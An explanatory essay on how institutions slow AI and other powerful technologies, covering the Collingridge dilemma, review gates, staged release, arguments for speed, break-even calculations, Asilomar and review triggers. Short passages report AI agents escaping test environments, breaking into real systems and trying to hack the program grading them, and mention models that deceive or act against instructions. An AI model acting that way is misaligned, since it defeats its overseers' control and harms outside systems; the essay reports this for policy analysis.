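# How institutions slow the deployment of powerful technologies: review gates, staged release and accountability

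## Why powerful technologies are held back before wide use

In many industries, a company may not put a powerful technology to use until someone has examined it. A medicines regulator reviews trial results before a drug goes on sale, and an aviation authority certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Software firms had looser habits, publishing programs and then fixing the faults that users found. AI developers adopted the same habits, and companies and governments have only in the past few years begun to build the kind of institutions for AI that medicine and aviation have had for decades.

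### The basic terms

A general-purpose technology has uses across most of the economy. Electricity, the standard example, powers refrigerators, trams and operating theatres, and the people who built the first power stations could not have foreseen all its uses. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, such as the newest and strongest model behind a chatbot. It loses that status as better models arrive. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies both "frontier" and "general-purpose" to AI systems that learn from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task. The distinction is useful because an old or small model can serve many purposes and still need less scrutiny than the strongest one.

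Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. A bank that lets only its clerks use a new program for scoring loan applications has still deployed it, because the bank uses the scores to answer real applicants.

A review gate is a point in a project beyond which work cannot continue until a named person or body has examined specified evidence and given approval. For example, when an electrician wires a house, an inspector looks at the cables before the plasterer covers them. The inspector has a checklist and the authority to refuse approval, and comes while faults are still cheap to fix.

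Staged release widens access in steps, with conditions to meet before each step. Many countries license new drivers this way. Learners drive beside an instructor, then alone, and in some places they may carry young passengers at night only after a further period without an offence.

An accountability structure consists of the boards, auditors, reporting channels and legal duties that make people answer for their decisions. The treasurer of a sports club, for example, works within a small one. A second person checks the accounts, the members can vote the treasurer out, and the law punishes theft.

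### The Collingridge dilemma

Unlike a building's wiring, a new technology often has no obvious right time for inspection. The best-known explanation comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston. Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Collingridge wrote that while a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but once the consequences show, "control has become costly and slow".

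The two halves of Collingridge's dilemma have different causes. Knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become visible only when firms build it into products and sell them at scale, and when people adjust their behaviour around it. Control weakens because by then many people have an interest in keeping things as they are, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe how technologies that have spread come to depend on one another, so that development continues along a set course. The car is one of the technologies whose history Collingridge studied. Suburbs, filling stations and out-of-town supermarkets all depend on it, and a government that wanted fewer cars would have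 to deal with all of them.

The benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and easy to sell, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this disparity as the main reason innovation is difficult for law and regulation to handle. Many of the people who will lose do not know it at the start, unlike those who expect to gain.

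Some technologies have been controlled successfully, so the dilemma does not always hold. Regulators could often recognise the danger from a new machine because it emitted pollutants they already knew. Civil aviation and nuclear power were too complex for anyone to calculate their risks reliably, but the conditions for controlling them were unusually good. A fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected deaths from radiation. The article notes that a few decades without catastrophe may be too short a time to judge the risk of rare catastrophes, which is a serious reservation about using nuclear power as a model.

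Scholars have also questioned the dilemma's assumptions. Liebert and Schmidt identify three, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and note that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". Researchers and funders can change a technology's course at many points during its development, whereas the dilemma is framed around a government looking for the right moment to step in from outside. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, similarly treats the dilemma as the result of human decisions and institutions, and therefore as something deliberate regulation can ease.

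Collingridge, as Genus and Stirling describe his view, favoured decisions that people can reverse, because an error matters little if people discover it quickly and can correct it cheaply. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and watching the "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He was wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also saw competition as an obstacle, because rivals racing to develop the same option stop considering others.

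Review gates and staged release put this advice into practice. At a gate, reviewers demand evidence while it is still easy to refuse approval. Releasing a technology to a thousand users before a hundred million shows how people actually use it while withdrawing it would still disrupt few of them. Both measures lengthen the period in which people know something about the technology and can still act on it, though neither eliminates the dilemma.

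### Many uses, fast spread and no sure recall

That period is harder to find when a single product serves many uses. A drug has an intended use, and reviewers can test it for that. Ziosi and colleagues argue that reviewers of a frontier model must also consider the misuses they can foresee, and that the methods for doing so are immature. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it and on the tools and other software it works with. There is also no settled way to combine the risks, so it is unclear whether a model that gives dangerous help in one field but is harmless in the rest should be judged unacceptable.

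*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar difficulty in the history of regulation. Risks have been hard to manage when an innovation created a general capability and the harm depended on how people chose to use it, as with smartphones and driving. The article places AI in an even more difficult group, alongside synthetic biology and nanotechnology, where one name covers very different activities. A rule based on the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and small technical changes may be enough to avoid it.

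Older regulation relied on technologies spreading slowly. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Advocates of pollution control often lost the early arguments and won later, when there was more traffic and more evidence. Such delays are tolerable if a technology spreads over decades and the damage can be repaired. But an AI company can give all its existing customers a new model on the day of release, so advocates of regulation may not get another chance to win the argument. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the Collingridge dilemma with the "pacing problem", legal scholars' term for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. According to earlier research it cites, generative AI spread faster than policy developed, so many risks came to light only after wide deployment.

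Whether anyone can undo a release depends on its form. If a model runs on the developer's own computers and customers use it over the internet, the developer can switch it off in minutes. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or someone steals them, anyone may keep a copy and the developer cannot recall them all. On Collingridge's criteria, a hosted model compares well with a power station because its owner can alter it overnight. But altering one product is a smaller change than redirecting what an industry builds. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge distinguished the two, since a particular error can be easy to correct even when society has little control over the technology as a whole. Switching off a hosted model also doesn't undo the harm users have already done with it, and it hurts every business that relies on it.

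*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) emphasizes acting early. It concludes from the history of the internet that early design choices and security protocols shape governance problems for a long time, and it warns that the present opportunity to set up good rules may not last.

Even an early delay helps only if somebody can use the time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that when people called for a pause in 2023, AI models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers had little to study about these dangers. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful now, because current models do show this behaviour. His judgement of 2023 is open to doubt, since governments could have used the time to write rules even if researchers had no suitable models. It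 is still useful to judge any proposed delay as he does, by what people will know or have built by the end that they lack at the start.

### What to slow, and who can slow it

"Slowing AI" can refer to training, internal deployment or public release, and the effects differ. Postponing training delays every later stage, and nobody can misuse or steal the capability in the meantime. Limiting internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can contain a model that might act against instructions and stop it from speeding up work on its successor. Holding back public release protects against misuse by outsiders and early dependence on the model, but the company's own staff may continue to use it and train the next one.

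News reports have confused delays in training a model with delays in releasing it. In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported the announcement in those terms, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opened by describing a pause in the model's release. Amodei had paused some releases and limited the internal use of one model, as Johnson's own quotations from him show, but those were separate decisions. The pretraining delay did not affect products already on sale, as Rojas (2026) made clear in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

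Internal deployment gets the least outside attention of the three. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems in-house first, yet far less is known about how they decide to do so than about their public launches. Some researchers suspect that developers largely lack internal rules for such decisions. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would not cover this period.

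The developer, outside assessors or the state can slow any of these steps. The developer knows the most and can act the same day, but it also bears the commercial cost of waiting and usually sets its own standard of acceptable risk. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how frequent catastrophic accidents may be. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves at all, and said that Amodei was proposing a slowdown while his company was winning the race.

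Outside assessors can test a model and examine how the developer trained it, but they can stop a release only if a contract or a law gives them that right. The state can forbid a release and impose rules on all competitors at once, so that no company falls behind by being careful, but it is usually the last to learn of a problem. Even where the state requires no review before release, its courts can still act afterwards. The California report cites the prosecution of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disrupted the early internet in 1988, as evidence that a lack of formal rules does not mean a lack of oversight.

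Collingridge observed that by the time people understand a technology's effects, the technology is hard to control. AI adds a second problem, because the developer holds most of the knowledge while the state holds most of the authority. Outside assessors are useful largely because they can pass knowledge from the developer to the state.

### The situation in late 2026

These questions became urgent in 2026. Over the summer, by Johnson's account, models from several leading companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases broke into real computer systems. Companies have since postponed training runs and launches and restricted their own staff's use of new models. Earlier in the year, a US government order temporarily took models off the market. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI called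 for limits on AI development on 30 November. Both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors by going slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

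Anyone who runs or judges a review process faces the following tasks in roughly this order. Delay does harm, and sometimes people die because of it, so reviewers need to consider the case for moving fast before anyone decides to slow down. If some delay is justified, somebody must settle which systems need review, gather the evidence, and decide whether to release, delay or stop. After a decision to release, they need to widen access in steps and have a way to pull back. The people who decide must answer to boards, auditors and colleagues who report problems, and increasingly to governments that want to examine a model before its public release. A process that seems well designed can still fail if the people inside it have grown used to ignoring warnings. Evidence for this comes from inquiries into past accidents and from surveys and experiments on safety culture, the shared habits that shape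 how an organisation treats risk.

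## The case for moving fast and the price of delay

Before designing a review process, an institution has to decide how much delay is justified. A few of the arguments for speed rest on good data, while others rest on guesses about how China or superhuman AI would behave.

### Permission by default

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the most general argument for moving fast in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks courts, competitors and changing social habits can deal with most problems as they appear. One of his main examples is the internet of the 1990s, when American companies launched new services without asking a regulator first. He also warns that officials who always plan for the worst case will block very beneficial uses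 of technology.

Thierer's approach relies on remedies that apply after harm has occurred. A court can make a company pay for a faulty kettle because the injured customer knows who made it. Tracing a cyberattack to the AI model that a stranger used to plan it is much harder, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company owns. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but doubts that liability alone can ensure safety. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), because the companies' incentives do not match the public's. Karpf thinks that leaving a handful of companies to race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

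Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", applied a similar attitude inside one company. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, told prospective investors in 2012 that moving fast let Facebook build more and learn faster, as Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* recounts. Andrew Bosworth, a long-serving Facebook executive, later defended the retired slogan in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*. He compares the company to a hiker on top of a hill who must go down before climbing the higher mountains beyond it. On this reading, Facebook was prepared to break its own success, as when it opened to everybody and risked losing the college students who already liked it.

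In 2014, Zuckerberg changed Facebook's motto from "Move fast and break things" to "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. He told a developers' conference that fixing bugs had slowed the company down more than tolerating them had sped it up, according to the transcript at Singju Post. He still wanted speed but had concluded that it depended on reliable systems. Neither motto did much to protect people outside the company who might be harmed by what it broke.

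### Small and frequent releases

Software researchers have since tested whether speed and reliability conflict. The best-known work is *Accelerate* (2018) by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who collected more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations across four years. They measured speed by how often a team releases changes and how long a finished change takes to reach users, and reliability by the share of changes that fail and the time it takes to restore service. In 2017, the best teams released changes 46 times as often as the worst and recovered from failures 170 times faster, and their changes were a fifth as likely to fail, according to the publisher's online excerpt (IT Revolution, 2022).

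The likely explanation is that a small release contains few changes. When something breaks, engineers have few places to look and little to undo.

Forsgren and her co-authors also asked about external approval, meaning sign-off by a senior manager or a "change approval board" outside the team. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their finding that external approval correlated with slower releases and slower recovery, but not with the failure rate. DORA, the research group that grew out of these surveys and has belonged to Google since 2018, reached a similar view in its 2019 survey. Heavy approval processes lead teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which fail more often, according to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*. DORA recommends that a colleague check each change and that automated tests catch the bad ones.

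These surveys have weaknesses. The researchers recruited through their own mailing lists and social media and asked readers to invite friends, and every figure is a respondent's own estimate. A survey at one moment also cannot show whether releasing often makes teams reliable or being reliable lets them release often. Forsgren and colleagues also report results that complicate the link between speed and reliability. In 2016 the middle group had more failures than the slowest group. In 2017 the slowest teams sped up and became less reliable, and the researchers suggest this was probably because they pushed for pace without investing in quality.

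*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their computer systems in 2019. Firms that made small, frequent releases had fewer failures. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. This doesn't prove that the boards are useless, because firms send them the riskiest changes, and a team that expects hard questions may fix a weak proposal before the review. The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old, so the data give little support for abolishing governance.

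AI has made these findings less certain, because programmers who use it can produce far more code. Spotify's monthly count of merged changes (those added to the main body of code) more than doubled, and the company reviewed its quality controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5% fall in throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes, and a 7.2% rise in instability, its measure of releases that fail or need urgent repair. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people, found that heavier users of AI now had higher throughput but still had more instability. DORA also checked whether the extra speed made up for the failures, for example by letting teams fix bugs sooner, and found no evidence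 that it did. Its May 2026 report warns that adding AI worsens the existing problems of organisations with weak engineering, according to the summary in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

All of this evidence concerns failures that engineers can repair. In these surveys, a failed change degrades a service or needs a fix, and the usual remedy is to restore the old version. An AI company can follow the advice when it adjusts a chatbot's interface. A new frontier model looks more like one of the FCA's major changes, because nobody can split it into many small ones. DORA would keep boards for decisions that weigh time to market against business risk, which include the release of a frontier model.

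### Learning from use, and the fear of a sudden jump

OpenAI has long defended early release by arguing that society learns about AI by using it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models, watching how people use each one and applying the lessons to the next. It said this would let people and governments see what AI can do and adapt their rules before much more powerful systems arrived.

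Programmers know the argument well. *Safer, Not Later* (2023), an essay on software practice, adds two observations to the usual advice about reviewing and testing code. Some bugs appear only when users interact with the program, and slowing development does not by itself reveal bugs, so a delay helps only if someone uses the time.

Putting a technology into use is a good way to find faults that are common, quick to appear and easy to see, but a poor way to learn about rare disasters, or about harms that build up over years while people become dependent on the product, which is Collingridge's problem again. Some lessons also come without a public release. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down, and one is an incident during a test, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program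 grading them. The industry learned a great deal from this, though nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

A related worry is that delay makes the eventual change more abrupt. Suppose governments forbid the training of larger models for three years while chip factories keep running. When the ban ends, developers can use three years' worth of new chips at once, and the public sees in one month advances that would otherwise have arrived gradually. AI researchers call the unused capacity an overhang. OpenAI argued in the same 2023 essay that starting earlier would leave less spare computing power and so make a gradual transition more likely. Critics found this hard to reconcile with reports in 2024 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking trillions of dollars for new chip factories.

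Whether an overhang forms depends on which activities stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because the company's research continued meanwhile, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A company can evidently make up most of the lost time if only one activity pauses. This partly supports the overhang argument, but it is also a reason to slow research as well as training. Regulators could also make any jump in capabilities smaller by lifting limits gradually.

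### Rivals who will not wait

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country may lose its lead. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The US government also leans toward moving fast. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

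Amodei's answer to commercial competition is a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses the market to spread them. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that a company speeds up the whole field by staying there.

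Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but objects that, to set an example from the front, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, and that it draws its competitors into the race too. He considers Anthropic's own safety practices woefully inadequate, and if he is right, competitors gain little by copying them. He also points out that Amodei concedes the method still works to some extent from second place. Amodei's evidence is mainly his own experience of hiring, so it is hard to tell how many practices have spread this way or whether they were the ones that matter.

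The disagreement over China is mostly about how long a slowdown needs to last. Amodei, who rejects a pause, believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

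The danger of falling behind also needs more proof than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. A deal with China would not be easy either. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has dismissed the American slowdown proposal as a "Cold War tactic". The rivalry is a good reason to keep any unilateral delay shorter than the American lead, which still leaves room for delays of weeks or months.

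### Lives lost while waiting

The most serious argument for speed is that people die while they wait, and the evidence comes from medicine. Newspapers can find the victims when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, but people who die because the agency kept a good drug off the market do not know what would have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay by the economist Alex Tabarrok, describes these people as lying in "an invisible graveyard".

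In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the harm to patients from a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that new drugs work, as well as that they are safe. He found that the number of new drugs after the law was less than half what he expected from earlier trends, and saw little sign that those drugs were any better. He estimated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their prescription spending. Other economists later found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. Counting new drugs also gives a cure the same weight as a near-copy of an existing pill.

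Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a change that sped up drug review. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and set deadlines for its decisions. Philipson's team estimated that patients who got drugs sooner gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. The estimate supports faster review more than weaker review, because some of the time saved was time that applications had spent in a queue. A government worried about delay can begin by paying for more reviewers.

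The same reasoning may apply to AI, and Amodei feels it strongly even though he wants to slow down. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will eventually die anyway. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept them as healthy as young adults. On those figures, building it would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds roughly 97%.

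That percentage depends on counting only people who are alive today, and on superintelligence delivering the 1,400 years. Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety research, and in many of them the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by contrast, counts future generations and concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. The stakes in releasing a single AI model are also much smaller than the cure of all disease. Medical researchers can keep using the previous model during a review, so patients lose only the extra benefit the new model would have brought in that time.

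### The break-even rule

A delay is worthwhile if the fall in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the loss from the disaster, exceeds the benefit people forgo while they wait. Suppose a new AI system would bring $1 billion of benefit a month and a disaster would cost $500 billion. A three-month delay would cost $3 billion, which is 0.6% of $500 billion, so it must cut the probability of disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points, for example from 2% to below 1.4%. A loss of that size is plausible. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

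A review can break even overall even though its later months cost more than they are worth, because reviewers usually learn the most from the first tests. Suppose the first month of review cuts the probability by 0.4 percentage points, the second by 0.15 and the third by 0.05. Together they cut it by 0.6 points, so the three months just break even. But each month costs $1 billion, and the first is worth $2 billion, the second $750 million and the third $250 million, so the reviewers should stop after the first.

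Any estimate of how much a delay reduces risk must also account for what everyone else does. If a careful company's delay hands the lead to a careless one, the overall risk may go up. A delay can also slow progress by more or less than its own length. Amodei has proposed a law requiring companies to wait between finishing a model and using it to help build the next, and Lifland has estimated the effect of such a wait. If companies waited 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they show how repeating a short pause can delay automation more than taking a longer pause once.

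### How strict a drug trial should be

Medical statisticians have applied this kind of reasoning to the standard of proof. A drug trial can mistakenly pass a drug that does nothing or fail one that works. With a fixed number of patients, a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. A larger trial reduces both errors but takes longer, so other patients wait. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, whether it is meant for a mild illness or a deadly one.

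*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) replaced the single conventional threshold with a separate calculation for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. It used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and to find the trial design with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. A useless drug would pass about one time in four, but this risk is acceptable under the method because patients have so little to lose. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

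Campaigners have tended to quote only one side of the study's findings. Tabarrok drew on an early version to argue that the FDA is far too conservative, and a Mercatus Center paper cites the same version to support the claim that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious. But by the study's figures, the agency is not cautious enough for prostate cancer. The study also leaves out some costs of a lenient standard, such as what health systems would spend on drugs that do nothing. Its method is still useful to anyone who designs a review of AI models, since it suggests matching the strictness of each test to the harm from each kind of mistake. However, AI reviewers would not have the tables of deaths and disability that made the study's calculations possible.

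### When each industry should adopt

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, an old technology improves slowly and a new one quickly, and nobody knows at first whether the new one is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at an unpredictable date, harm the industries that have adopted the technology, and leave some of them unable to go back to the old one.

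Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that a technology is safe. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous has dropped to about 8%.

The formula in their online appendix amounts to a running version of the break-even rule. An industry should adopt the technology when

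yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss.

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is dangerous, and η is the chance that the industry cannot go back. The loss is the total cost, in today's money, of being stuck with a harmful technology. With μ at 20%, λ at 10% and η at 50%, their product is 1% a year. An industry that would gain $1 billion a year should then adopt only if getting stuck would cost less than $100 billion. After the ten years without a disaster, that limit rises to about $250 billion. Safe uses therefore come before risky ones, and adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates.

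The model also implies, paradoxically, that faster technical progress should lead society to adopt the technology more slowly if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In the model, the technology improves whether or not anyone uses it, so an industry that waits gives up a modest gain now and can adopt a better version later. An industry that adopts early risks getting stuck with a technology that does more damage every year.

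The model's result depends on its assumptions. In the basic model, people learn about the technology as time passes. If they could learn only by using it, as OpenAI argues, they would learn nothing by waiting, and early adoption would look better. The assumption that industries may be unable to stop using the technology matters just as much. If they could always stop (η at zero), every industry could adopt at once and drop the technology on the day it proved harmful.

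Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that private companies adopt new technologies too soon because they do not bear all the damage they cause. A rule that treats all industries alike helps but generally cannot correct this fully, because some uses are much more dangerous than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred remedy as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular industries.

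### Where the sums fail

The break-even rule assumes that the losses from a disaster can be compensated. Human extinction cannot be, and if its loss is set at infinity, any reduction in risk justifies any delay, so the rule no longer helps anyone choose between six weeks and sixty years. Smaller disasters can also be irreversible. A company that holds back a model's weights can still publish them next month, but it cannot take them back afterwards, and the rule leaves out the value of keeping that choice open.

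Another difficulty is that nobody can measure the probabilities. Drug reviewers can count deaths among thousands of patients, but there is no such sample of AI catastrophes. Quartz cites a 2022 survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 10% for an existential disaster, and individual estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. A change of 0.6 points is too small to detect within that range. It can still help for a company to work out how large a reduction in risk would justify the delay and ask its reviewers, before the delay begins, which test results would move their estimate that far. If no possible result would change the decision, the company should not spend three months on the tests.

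The rule also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A company might lose $1 billion of sales a month by waiting and at most $50 billion, its entire value, in a disaster. For its shareholders, a three-month delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of disaster by more than 6 percentage points, ten times the figure for society as a whole. A regulator has the opposite bias if the public blames it for disasters but never for delays. Even someone impartial would have to decide whose risk counts. A patient who joins a drug trial accepts a danger in the hope of a cure and can refuse, whereas the release of a frontier model can endanger people who have never used it and were not asked for their consent.

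## Deciding which systems must be reviewed

A company that reviewed every small update as thoroughly as a new frontier model would release very little, so it needs a rule for deciding what to review. Biologists had to write such a rule for recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, before anyone knew how dangerous the experiments were.

### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what they called recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce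 the pause, but scientists generally kept to it.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match containment to each experiment's estimated hazard and to hold back a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed unit with airlocks, and ranked the host bacteria by how poorly they survived outside the laboratory.

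Nobody had measured the hazards, so the NIH judged them largely by how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. Random fragments of monkey DNA needed stricter containment than bird DNA, and bird DNA needed stricter containment than frog DNA. A researcher could look up the required containment level before starting work.

Researchers then tested the risks that had prompted the rules. The usual laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in people. When NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only basic precautions.

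The biologists had an easier task because few laboratories could do the work, many depended on public grants, and hardly any companies had products to sell. Their meeting also largely left out deliberate misuse. AI reviewers can match safeguards to hazards, as the biologists did, but they will find it harder to relax the rules later. Biologists were using much the same bacteria in 1980 as in 1975, so each safe experiment was evidence about the next. AI developers release a stronger model every few months, so the old model's good record is weaker evidence about the new one.

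### What can trigger a review

An institution that reviews AI systems could use any of the following triggers.

| Trigger | When it fires | How a developer could avoid it | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) | Before training starts | Train a small model on a large one's answers | Catches large but harmless models and misses efficient, dangerous ones |
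| Measured capability | During or after training | Test the model half-heartedly | Gives unclear results near the threshold |
| Size of the jump over the last model | Once someone can compare the two | Make many small improvements | Flags large gains in harmless skills |
| Intended use | When the developer describes the product | Describe it narrowly | Misses uses nobody foresaw |
| Number of users | After release | Split the product into several services | Misses a dangerous model with few users |

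Compute is an attractive criterion for review because a developer can calculate it in advance. For the usual kind of language model, the number of calculations in pretraining is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. But a fixed limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below a limit set at 10²⁶.

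Capability is closer to what reviewers care about, though a poor test can miss it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Good tests can also be inconclusive. By early 2026 the company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish (Anthropic, 2026).

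A rule that requires review after a large jump in capability also needs a time limit, or a developer could avoid review by improving a model gradually. From October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computation, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The earlier limit was three months, but the company found that this led teams to run tests often rather than improve the tests.

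These weaknesses are a reason to combine triggers. Institutions can use a simple measure available early, such as compute, to decide which developers have to run tests, then use the test results to decide which safeguards those developers need. The number of users is the least useful trigger for frontier models, because a model that only a few hundred researchers use to build its successor may be among the riskiest.

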